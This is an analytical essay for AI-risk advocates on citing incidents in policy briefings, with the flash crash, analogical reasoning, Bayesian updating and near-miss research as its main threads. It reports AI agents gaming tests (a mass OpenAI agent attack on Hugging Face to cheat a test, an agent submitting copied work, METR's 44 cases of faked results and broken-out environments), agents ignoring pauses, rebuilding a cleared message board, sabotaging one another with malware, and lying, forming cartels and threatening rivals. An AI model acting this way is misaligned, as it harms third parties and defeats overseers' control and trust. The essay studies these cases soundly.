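All or nearly all of the agents were copies of two OpenAI models, and about 95% were copies of the unreleased one. They worked for the same principal, and those with impossible tasks had the same goal, a passing score. Hugging Face, their victim, had no agent bargaining with them. The agents made no demands or threats against Hugging Face, and no negotiation broke down.

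Collusion is the closest match among the three ways in which agents fail together, because the agents cooperated at the expense of others when they should not have. The match is imperfect because OpenAI wanted them to work separately rather than compete. The term "unsanctioned coordination" is plainer and easier to defend.

The agents got in one another's way. Some ignored requests to pause, and one complained that another had overwritten its work. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. This was miscoordination, and an advocate should not present it as the start of a war between machines. Some agents also declined to take part in the attack after reading about it, and OpenAI quotes them describing it as unethical.

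The incident shows that agents can find and help one another without anyone connecting them. An official who assumes that separate agents will stay separate should hear about it. To show conflict between rival principals, an advocate would need a case in which agents acting for different parties made incompatible demands and could not reconcile them.

### Sorting the other incidents of 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Nothing in that description required the models to interact, so on this evidence the breaches are single-agent incidents, even though they involved three models and three organisations.

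OpenAI's investigation found another single-agent case. An agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead exploited a flaw in the testing system, copied the original and submitted the copy. This was much the same kind of cheating as in the Hugging Face attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. One agent can do any of these alone, so 44 is not a count of multi-agent incidents. Some may involve several agents, since METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but an advocate would have to check each incident to find out.

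### Citing a case that is still changing

The Hugging Face attack is an appealing example because it is recent and officials may already have heard of it. It involved current models, whereas the war game in the previous section used models that are now obsolete. Unlike the simulations, it also harmed a real company.

The account of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident changed repeatedly within six weeks. Hugging Face first reported an intrusion, and OpenAI then said that its agents were responsible. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, records that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that some other incidents were separate. Dubach considers such changes harmless if they are dated, because readers can then see what was known and when. The common account of the motive also changed, so a minister told in July that the agents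 had gone to steal the answers would have needed a correction in August.

OpenAI's responsibility for the attack has not been in doubt since 21 July. Broad claims like this tend to hold up longer than details about motive, method or exact numbers, so they are a safer basis for an argument. The accounts of the flash crash and the German petrol stations changed years later, so waiting does not fully protect against error.

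Advocates should handle commentary separately. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests that it could be the last. The author presents this as a personal view, so advocates should not attribute it to METR.

As the evidence stood in early October 2026, a briefing could describe the attack like this:

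"In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, apparently to cheat on a test. The figures come from METR's report of 26 August, which relied on data that OpenAI supplied."

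## Testing an analogy between an incident and a catastrophe

Even a carefully checked incident is evidence only about itself until someone connects it to another case. To connect the flash crash to the quarrel over the gas field, an advocate has to argue that because the two cases are alike in some respects, they will be alike in another. Philosophers have worked out a good deal about when such arguments from analogy succeed.

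### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy. One case, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature or something like it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this form to argue that other planets might support life, since they orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does.

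Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy, and an extra resemblance can even weaken it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold makes life less likely, so the analogy better supports life on ancient Mars. Similarly, adding that trading programs and states' agents are both automated and complex doesn't strengthen a briefing unless automation and complexity helped cause the harm.

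In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the resemblances between two cases from the connections within each case. Reid's argument for life on other planets listed plenty of resemblances, but he had no reason to think that turning on an axis has anything to do with supporting life. Hesse required a causal connection within the source case, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential property or cause.

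Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks these rules are slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin correctly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with electricity in the laboratory, although he knew of no cause that linked them. Bartha asks that the source have a clear connection, causal or not, and that there be no "critical disanalogy", a known difference that would break the connection in the target.

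English judges have long reasoned like this. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the critical difference between the cases was the chance to inspect.

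Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in relations, whether or not the things related are alike. An analogy between a stock market and a gas field can therefore hold even though the two look nothing alike. There is no formula for deciding which differences are critical. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal logic, so someone has to examine the facts of each pair of cases. Even a good analogy often shows only that an idea deserves investigation.

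### How officials misuse analogies

Policymakers rarely set out their analogies so carefully. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials compared Vietnam with Munich in 1938, Korea in 1950 and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argued that these comparisons shaped the decisions as well as helping to justify them, because officials used them to judge what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which responses might work. George Ball, a senior diplomat, had written out the differences between Korea and Vietnam, including the weakness of the government in Saigon, but officials continued to use the Korean comparison.

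An official who accepts a comparison may take a remedy from it as well as a warning. For example, someone who learns about AI conflict through a comparison with the flash crash could conclude that AI agents need circuit breakers, which may be the wrong remedy.

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by the historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, describes a cautionary case in which officials took a small incident as a sign of catastrophe. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic. The government vaccinated some 40 million people. No epidemic came, and the programme ended that December after reports linked the vaccine to a paralysing illness.

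Neustadt and May advise officials to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to list similarities and differences before discussing what to do. They also recommend asking what new evidence would change people's minds, a question Dr. Russell Alexander put to his fellow advisers on swine flu. An advocate should be able to answer it. For example, someone who claims that language-model agents are prone to escalate might agree to drop that claim if current models reliably made peace when playing the 2024 war game under its original rules.

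Maas, who warned in 2018 about relying on familiar accidents, returned to the problem in *AI Is Like…* (2023), a review of 55 analogies for AI and their implications for policy. The choice of analogy can influence which officials feel responsible. For example, a minister will probably call the financial regulator after hearing about a flash crash, but the defence ministry after hearing about an arms race.

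### The flash crash beside the gas field

The table compares the crash with the gas-field scenario. The right-hand column lists assumptions in the scenario, which is invented, so a match in any row shows only that the scenario is consistent with the crash.

| | Flash crash | Gas-field scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Programs traded within seconds, and prices fell within minutes | Bargaining lasts until Friday, but attacks could follow one another in seconds |
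| Adaptation | Fairly simple rules reacted to prices and trading volume | Each agent can revise its plans as it learns about the other |
| Strategic intent | Little, apart from Sarao's false orders | Each agent tries to change what the other will do |
| Threats | None | The dispute turns on one |
| Reversibility | Most prices recovered by 3:00 p.m., and exchanges cancelled the worst trades | Nobody can cancel a blackout or the deaths it causes |
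| Authority able to halt and cancel | Exchanges, with regulators above them | None above the two states |

These differences are large, but each one weakens only the conclusions that depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against Hesse, who treated some properties as essential whatever conclusion the argument was meant to support. The advocate therefore has to test the analogy separately for each conclusion.

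The conclusion that holds up best is that testing agents separately will miss some dangers. In the gas-field scenario, as in 2010, the danger comes from a combination. Here it is two commitments, each of which would do little damage if the other side gave way. None of the differences in the table undermines this parallel, and adaptation strengthens it, because an agent that adjusts to its opponent is hard to judge without one. However, testing one agent alone might well reveal that it is willing to bind itself to a threat, which is a large part of the danger, whereas the selling rule in 2010 looked harmless on its own.

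The claim that events can move faster than human supervisors can follow applies to only part of the gas-field scenario. The two governments have until Friday, so speed does not explain why the bargaining fails. Speed would matter afterwards, if the second agent responded to the first attack before any person had understood it.

The analogy fails for the circuit breaker. If the five-second pause in Chicago worked, it was because one exchange controlled all the trading in that contract and no trading program had a reason to resist. No institution has comparable control over two hostile states. A strategic agent that expected a pause might attack before it began, or announce that it would treat a pause as an attack. The two states could still agree in advance on a mutual halt, but the case for one would have to rest on arms control or experiments rather than the flash crash.

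The crash also cannot support the claim that AI agents will threaten one another, because an analogy can only transfer features that its source has, and the crash involved no threats. Sarao's false orders come closest, since they misled others much as a state's agent might by exaggerating its strength, but they involved no demand.

Irreversible damage and the lack of a higher authority make the gas-field scenario worse than the crash, but strategic ability might make it less likely. A program that sells 9% of recent volume cannot foresee a crash, while an agent that understands its situation knows how much it would lose in a fight and can look for a settlement. The encyclopedia warns that advocates of an analogy play up the similarities and critics play up the differences. Advocates can also be partisan by mentioning only the frightening differences.

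### Auditing the thirteen case studies

Advocates often cite the report by Hammond and colleagues as a collection of real examples. Its overview table lists 13 case studies and marks which failure modes and risk factors each one represents. The table also distinguishes historical examples from results in existing research and from new experiments, which the researchers ran only when they had neither of the others.

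| Failure mode marked | Case studies | Historical | Existing research | New experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conflict | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Collusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None, only risk factors | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

In the table by Hammond and colleagues, the flash crash is the historical example in the row with no failure mode. They link it to network effects and destabilising dynamics, not to conflict. Anyone who cites their report to show that the crash was a conflict between AI agents contradicts it.

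Four of the five conflict cases come from research: the war game, the shared fishery, trading agents that learn to manipulate a market, and language-model agents that fail to develop cooperation over time. The fifth, "Dead Hands and Automated Deterrence", describes two historical events. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

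Neither event was a conflict between AI agents. People were flying the British plane, which was on the same side as the missile system, and one automated system was enough to destroy it, so the case fails the interaction test. Perimeter never launched anything, but it shows that one part of the gas-field scenario has happened, because a state has used a machine to make its promise of retaliation more credible. None of the 13 case studies is a real conflict between AI agents.

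Hammond and colleagues are open about this. They label their evidence clearly and write that there are not yet large numbers of interactions in which AI systems have partly opposed goals. Summarising the report as 13 real cases, or as five cases of conflict, is misleading.

Research has since come closer to the missing case. Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with malware that copied itself. Unlike the trading programs of 2010, they had incompatible goals and harmed one another on purpose. But this was an experiment, and one company ran all the agents.

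### One word for a fishery and a war

Part of the confusion comes from the word "conflict". Hammond and colleagues define it broadly enough to cover both an emptied lake and a nuclear exchange, since in each case some alternative would have left some agents better off and none worse off. They acknowledge that people often use the word more narrowly.

The broad definition might help researchers find remedies that work for both overfishing and war, since both leave everyone involved with less than they could have had. Fishing agents, for example, did better when they could talk, and states set up hotlines for a similar reason.

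For an official, though, the most important distinction is whether the agents intend harm, and the definition obscures it. A fishery can collapse without any agent wanting to harm another, as when the agents in GovSim miscalculate, whereas a war over a gas field requires one side to attack another deliberately. Evidence that language models overfish is therefore not evidence that they will make or carry out threats, even though the definition puts both under the same heading.

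Taken literally, the definition is also too narrow. Suppose the second state gives in to the threat and surrenders the whole field. The first state then has 100, the second has nothing, and neither has suffered any damage. No other division would help the second state without making the first worse off, so the definition does not count this outcome as a conflict, even though one agent took the field by threatening to switch off a country's electricity. Hammond and colleagues discuss extortion under the heading of conflict, so they presumably did not intend to exclude it.

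A briefing can avoid both problems by naming the mechanism, such as overuse, escalation or extortion. "Conflict" can stay as the chapter title.

### How far an incident should move a probability

Even a sound analogy leaves open how much an official's opinion should change. An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose the official gives a 5% chance to the catastrophic view, meaning the view that capable AI agents acting for rival states would be prone to ruinous conflict. An incident then occurs that was 90% likely if the view is right and 80% likely if it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

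0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.045 / 0.805,

or about 5.6%. If the incident was 80% likely on the catastrophic view and only 20% likely otherwise, the result is 0.04 / 0.23, or about 17%.

If the catastrophic view is right, the weaker incident has a 90% chance of happening and the stronger one has an 80% chance. The weaker incident should still barely change the official's opinion, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely an incident is if the view is right than if it is wrong. It would take about twelve independent incidents of the weaker kind to move the official as far as one of the stronger kind. Twelve retellings of the flash crash would count only once, because they all describe the same incident.

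The flash crash is almost certainly the weaker sort of evidence, because simple programs can crash a thin market whether or not far more capable agents would be good at settling disputes. Stronger evidence would have to be something a sceptic did not expect, such as a case in which two agents with different principals had a settlement available that both sides preferred, and one of them carried out a threat anyway.

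An advocate who claims that such an incident would be strong evidence for the catastrophic view must also accept that its absence is some evidence against it. If the incident was 80% likely to have happened by now under that view and 20% likely otherwise, its absence should lower the official's probability for the view from 5% to about 1.3%. The advocate's best answer is that few agents with different principals have yet had anything serious to fight over, so the incident was unlikely by now either way. With likelihoods of 4% and 1%, its absence lowers the probability only to about 4.9%, while its occurrence would still raise it to 17%. This answer is reasonable, but it gets weaker each year that such agents become more common without an incident.

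The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in standard Bayesian reasoning, facts that someone already knows cannot raise a probability again. An official who remembers the 2010 flash crash has, in principle, already taken it into account. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested a more modest use for analogies: showing that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a probability at all. Many officials have probably never considered whether two AI agents could start a war, and the flash crash may show them that the possibility is worth assessing, although they would need other evidence to estimate how likely it is.

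### Whether small failures resemble large ones

The underlying disagreement is about how catastrophes relate to the failures that happen now. Today's incidents are informative if catastrophes are larger versions of these failures or grow out of them, but if catastrophes differ in kind, the incidents could lead policymakers to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

One argument for continuity is that the same mechanism can operate at any scale. The booksellers' prices rose because the two programs' factors multiplied to more than 1. If two states each kept their military alert level at 1.1 times the other's, each full round would multiply both levels by 1.21, and after ten rounds they would be almost seven times as high. If one state used 0.9 instead, the product would be 0.99 and the levels would slowly fall. Hammond and colleagues cite Lewis Fry Richardson's work when they note that feedback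 loops can lead to military conflict as well as financial crashes. But the arithmetic only shows what would happen if states or their agents reacted in fixed proportion, and the bookselling case can't establish whether they do.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), also a co-author of the report on multi-agent risks, proposes that existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover, could come from smaller AI harms that accumulate and interact. These harms could weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. Writers on existential risk usually imagine one decisive event instead, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

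On Kasirzadeh's account, a small incident is part of the cause of the catastrophe, so the advocate does not need an analogy. The flash crash fits this account quite well in that fairly ordinary trading did damage in an already fragile market, but badly in that accumulation requires lasting harm and most of the losses had been reversed by three o'clock. A slow loss of trust in online information would be a better example, though it may not involve interaction between agents. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so officials cannot use her account to work out how many small harms are too many.

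The third argument is that the gap between today's agents and those in the scenario is narrowing. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began lying, forming cartels and threatening rivals in a simulated business contest. These were threats between language-model agents, which did not occur in the flash crash or the pricing cases. Anthropic then dropped that training from a later model and the behaviour disappeared. A sceptic could equally cite this as a developer learning from a small failure.

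The strongest argument against continuity is that strategic agents respond to the stakes. A pricing program treats a textbook and a warship alike, but an agent that understands what it could lose may behave quite differently in a large dispute. Clifton's model makes this precise. In the gas-field scenario, a settlement was impossible because the two agents' estimates of their own chances added up to 1.5, which exceeds 1 by more than 2c/d, or 0.4. If fighting would cost each side 60 instead of 20, that limit rises to 1.2. The sum of the estimates can exceed 1 by at most 1, which happens when both agents are certain of victory, so some division will always satisfy both. In this model, settlements fail more easily when fighting would do less damage, so a long record of small disputes between AI agents would make catastrophe look more likely than it is.

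That reassurance applies only to failures caused by private information. It does not apply to commitment races. Greater potential damage may even encourage these, because it gives the other side more reason to give way. Incident records also understate the risk, because a successful threat leaves only a concession to record. AI agents could therefore routinely extort one another without visible conflict until one of them refused.

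The other main argument against continuity is that institutions learn. American regulators approved a new rule five weeks after the flash crash, and a catastrophe would have to happen despite every repair that earlier failures had prompted. If repairs keep up with new harms, the harms don't accumulate, and frequent small failures may be a sign that people are noticing problems and fixing them. But repairs can fail, as the trading halts of August 2015 showed, and people can only learn from what they notice. Anderson points out that OpenAI once cleared its agents' message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again. He argues that such clean-ups leave behind the groups of agents that are hardest to remove. Rival states have even more trouble learning from each other's accidents, because they have reasons to hide them.

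The case for continuity is therefore fairly good for runaway reactions, where the agents need no understanding of one another and the same arithmetic applies at any scale. It is much weaker for threats and bargaining, on which the gas-field scenario depends, because understanding changes behaviour there. Researchers could test this part of the dispute by giving the same pair of agents the same quarrel many times, raising the damage from fighting from trivial to ruinous, and recording whether settlements become more or less common. They would need to run the series once with agents that can bind themselves to carrying out a threat and once with agents that cannot.

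## Presenting an incident so that it informs and does not reassure

An advocate can choose a suitable incident, describe it accurately and still leave an official less worried than before. For example, an official who hears that a market crashed and recovered within the hour may conclude that the market works. Researchers have studied parts of the question of how often people react this way, but usually not with AI as the subject or officials as the audience.

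### Whether incidents move policymakers

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. Much of the thinking about such events goes back to the political scientist John Kingdon, who spent the late 1970s interviewing people in and around the US federal government about health and transport. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described problems, proposals and politics as separate streams. Change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a "policy window", which is usually brief. A disaster can open the window, but Kingdon found that a disaster rarely put a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually had to confirm a worry that officials already had, come soon after similar events, or prove on later study to be a sign of a widespread problem.

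Thomas Birkland tested the idea in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his account, an event can focus attention if it is sudden and uncommon, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed one within 18 months of the tanker Exxon Valdez running aground in Alaska in 1989. Many other disasters led to little more than hearings, partly because nobody was ready with a proposal. An organised community of scientists and engineers wanted specific measures on earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

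By these criteria, the German petrol stations were not a focusing event, because their margins rose slowly and unnoticed. The flash crash and the attack on Hugging Face clearly were. In September 2026, ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties described the AI companies' recent disclosures as "warning shots" and asked House leaders to take up legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* adds that President Trump had called the fears a "hoax" that same week, and that the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the November elections. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was visible and there were plenty of bills, but the politics did not yet favour passing them.

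It can also be hard to tell which event influenced policymakers. In September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the talks told Semafor the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over his fears about AI. These anonymous accounts can't establish whether his resignation affected the senators more than an attack by about 700 agents, or whether the attack made them ready to listen to him. The second explanation would fit Kingdon's finding that events work in combination.

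### Stories, statistics and legislators

Two American experiments on state legislators or their offices produced different results on whether a story persuades better than figures do, as advocates often hear.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and the control group received only a description of the think tank. They then counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 offices responded to the control email, 128 would respond to the information and 134 to the story. Schiff and Schiff treat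 the two as equally effective.

The researchers also varied the subject of the emails, and found that legislators were as interested in the ethics of AI as in technological competition, so advocates may not need to present multi-agent risk as a race with China to get an answer. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy. But they ran the study in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and a legislator who now receives an AI briefing every week might be harder to interest.

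*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) measured something closer to a vote than a click is. The researchers invited all 7,387 state legislators with a working email address to a survey about childcare, and analysed 623 responses. Some legislators read a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple who could not find affordable care for their two children. Others read a plain argument for the same policies, the argument with a shortened story, or nothing.

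No version increased support for the policies. Compared with legislators who read nothing, those who read the story scored 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale of willingness to act on the policies, for instance by introducing a proposal or asking staff for a briefing. They also agreed more with arguments against the policies, such as the claim that public spending on childcare is wasteful. Adding the shortened story to the argument did no better than the argument alone.

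This is weaker evidence of a backfire than the paper's title suggests. If the story had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.044), and the researchers tested several outcomes. Only about one legislator in twelve took part. Childcare was also a familiar subject on which many already had a voting record, and liberals' support was already so high that it could hardly rise. Still, the story did not help, even though the same messages had increased support among the general public in a study the team ran at about the same time.

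Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators may distrust stories because they use them strategically themselves. This is a guess, but it fits both experiments. A story may get an office to open an email without persuading the legislator. An advocate would then use an incident such as a flash crash to get a meeting, and rely on the argument in the meeting itself.

Studies of the general public often find larger effects. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment on American climate policy with about 6,000 people. Belief that government responds to citizens rose by 0.5 standard deviations among people who watched a short fictional film, but by only 0.07 among those given facts about a new climate law. The film also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. Someone planning a public campaign could reasonably use this result, but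 it doesn't show how ministers would respond, since Winett and colleagues found that a message can influence voters without influencing their representatives.

### Why a lucky escape can reassure

People who learn that a danger passed without harm may conclude that it was never very dangerous. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied this reaction in research on near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. They count an event as a near miss only if the harm was avoided partly by chance.

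Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers tend to count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, two groups saw the same data about past failures, and one group also read a final paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The extra paragraph lowered the risk that people felt, which Dillon and Tinsley distinguish from the risk that they could calculate.

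How a near miss is described can reverse its effect on people's caution. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. This held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of experience. If a hurricane turns away from a town at the last moment, a resident whose house is untouched may stay at home next time, while one who finds a tree across the family's empty car may leave early.

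The researchers call a near miss "resilient" if people find it reassuring and "vulnerable" if they find it alarming. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an overview for workplace-safety professionals, describes the research as "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. Dillon-Merrill, who studies the subject, is more guarded. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, she writes that a close call might or might not make people more likely to prepare for the next disaster.

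An official who sees a market crash do no lasting damage can reasonably be somewhat reassured, but would be wrong to conclude that the risk is nearly zero. Suppose the official initially thinks it equally likely that the market is sturdy, so that one crash in ten does lasting damage, or fragile, so that one in two does. The official's estimate of the chance that a crash does lasting damage is then 30%. After one crash that does none, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the market is sturdy from 50% to about 64%, and the estimate falls to about 24%.

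The flash crash is easy to read as a sign of resilience because most prices recovered quickly. To describe it as almost a disaster, an advocate would have to name the disaster and explain what prevented it. One possible explanation is the time of day, since the crash happened at least an hour before the New York exchanges closed at 4:00. If it had begun at 3:50, the day might have ended with prices near their lowest point, and investors would have had all night to worry. This is conjecture, and an advocate should say so. The five-second pause in trading was deliberate, so if it stopped the fall, the disaster was avoided partly by design.

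Advocates cannot honestly present the Amazon textbook case as a near miss of this kind. Hammond and colleagues call it "amusing and fortunately harmless", but little luck was involved, since no buyer would have paid the price. Advocates who use it to explain a feedback loop should move on to another case soon afterwards, so that the official doesn't mainly remember laughing.

It is less clear how much of a part luck played in limiting the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face locked out the last agents, but many had already stopped for reasons that remain unknown. OpenAI did not know about the attack for roughly a week, as the ten House members stressed in their letter. Including both details would stop an official from assuming that somebody had the situation under control throughout.

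### Whether trivialisation happens with AI

Much of the worry about trivial examples assumes that the near-miss findings apply to a new subject. The people in those experiments judged physical and technical hazards, often ones that could hurt them or ruin their own project. A minister who hears about a stock-market crash from sixteen years ago is judging somebody else's accident and has to decide whether it is relevant to a different technology. The minister could be reassured, or could see the crash as a financial matter and think no further about AI.

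None of the experiments described here showed officials an account of an AI incident and measured whether it changed their view of catastrophe. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving one group of legislators an account of the flash crash that ends with the recovery, a second group the same account plus a sentence on what might have happened if the crash had come late in the day, and a third group nothing. They could then ask all three groups how likely a serious failure among interacting AI agents is, and whether they would ask their staff for a briefing on it. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 180 people per group, or 540 in all, which is fewer than Winett and colleagues had in their study.

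Until someone runs such a test, the near-miss studies are a reason to be careful about how a briefing ends, but not to avoid small incidents altogether, because they also found that how people interpret a near miss matters a great deal.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

The opposite fear is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial whose title was a call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

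Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three experiments in 2024 had a total of 10,800 participants, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not distort the result.

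The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines did rate the expected impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this drop was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

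An advocate can therefore describe the quarrel over the gas field to a general audience without much fear of making people indifferent to petrol prices. Officials, however, have to divide limited time and money among the dangers, whereas the participants rated each danger separately and could rate all of them highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, makes the same reservation. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

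The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms also has problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, one of which is that such talk increased hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both, and that rapid investment then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, someone would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

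People may also lose interest in scenarios. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises more readily over nearer harms, such as losing a job. Several of them work for organisations that run campaigns, so they know the problem first-hand but also have an interest in how others see it. They were writing about public engagement, and an official whose job is to plan for rare disasters may respond quite differently.

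### Opinion after the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a dramatic incident is not enough to change minds. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of US voters thought that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, the share was roughly the same in August 2025, almost a year before the attack.

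The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a sample of 1,277 adults, so the September figure alone has a margin of error of nearly three points, and the change may be noise. Even a real change would be hard to attribute to the attack, because by then a researcher had publicly quit over the danger of extinction, and 69% of those polled had followed the news that AI companies themselves were calling for a slowdown.

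Respondents may also take seriously the kind of event they have seen without concluding that a larger one is likely. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, describes an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. But hacking was a familiar danger long before AI agents did any, and one poll cannot show whether either number had changed.

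CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Multi-agent risk is awkward to explain to people with these worries, because its central claim is that damage can occur when nobody intends it. Listeners may assume there is a villain unless the advocate explains why there need not be one.

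All of these polls surveyed the public. Officials read polls, and in Kingdon's terms public opinion is part of the politics that can open or close a policy window, but we can't infer from a poll of voters what an official believes after a briefing.

### The flash crash in three versions

Advocates can describe only the incident, only the catastrophic scenario, or both. In the third approach, they begin with the incident, state how the scenario would differ, and then describe the scenario. No experiment described here compares all three approaches, so the choice rests on partial evidence and some judgement.

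The first version of a short passage on the flash crash keeps to the incident:

"On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 or 6% in minutes while trading programs resold the same contracts to one another. Prices began to recover after an automatic pause, and within the hour most shares were back at sensible levels."

An official can check every word of this account, and it requires no belief in future technology. It is probably the right choice for a financial regulator with a narrow question about trading. However, it tends to make readers complacent. Because the story ends well, a busy reader may conclude that the safeguards worked and have since been improved. It also leaves the official to work out the connection with more capable AI agents, and they may get it wrong or miss it entirely.

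The second version leaves out the crash:

Suppose two neighbouring states let AI agents negotiate over a gas field. One agent threatens to cut off the other country's electricity and binds itself so that it cannot back down. The other has already bound itself never to give in to threats. The power goes off on Friday, although neither government wanted this, and the second agent responds.

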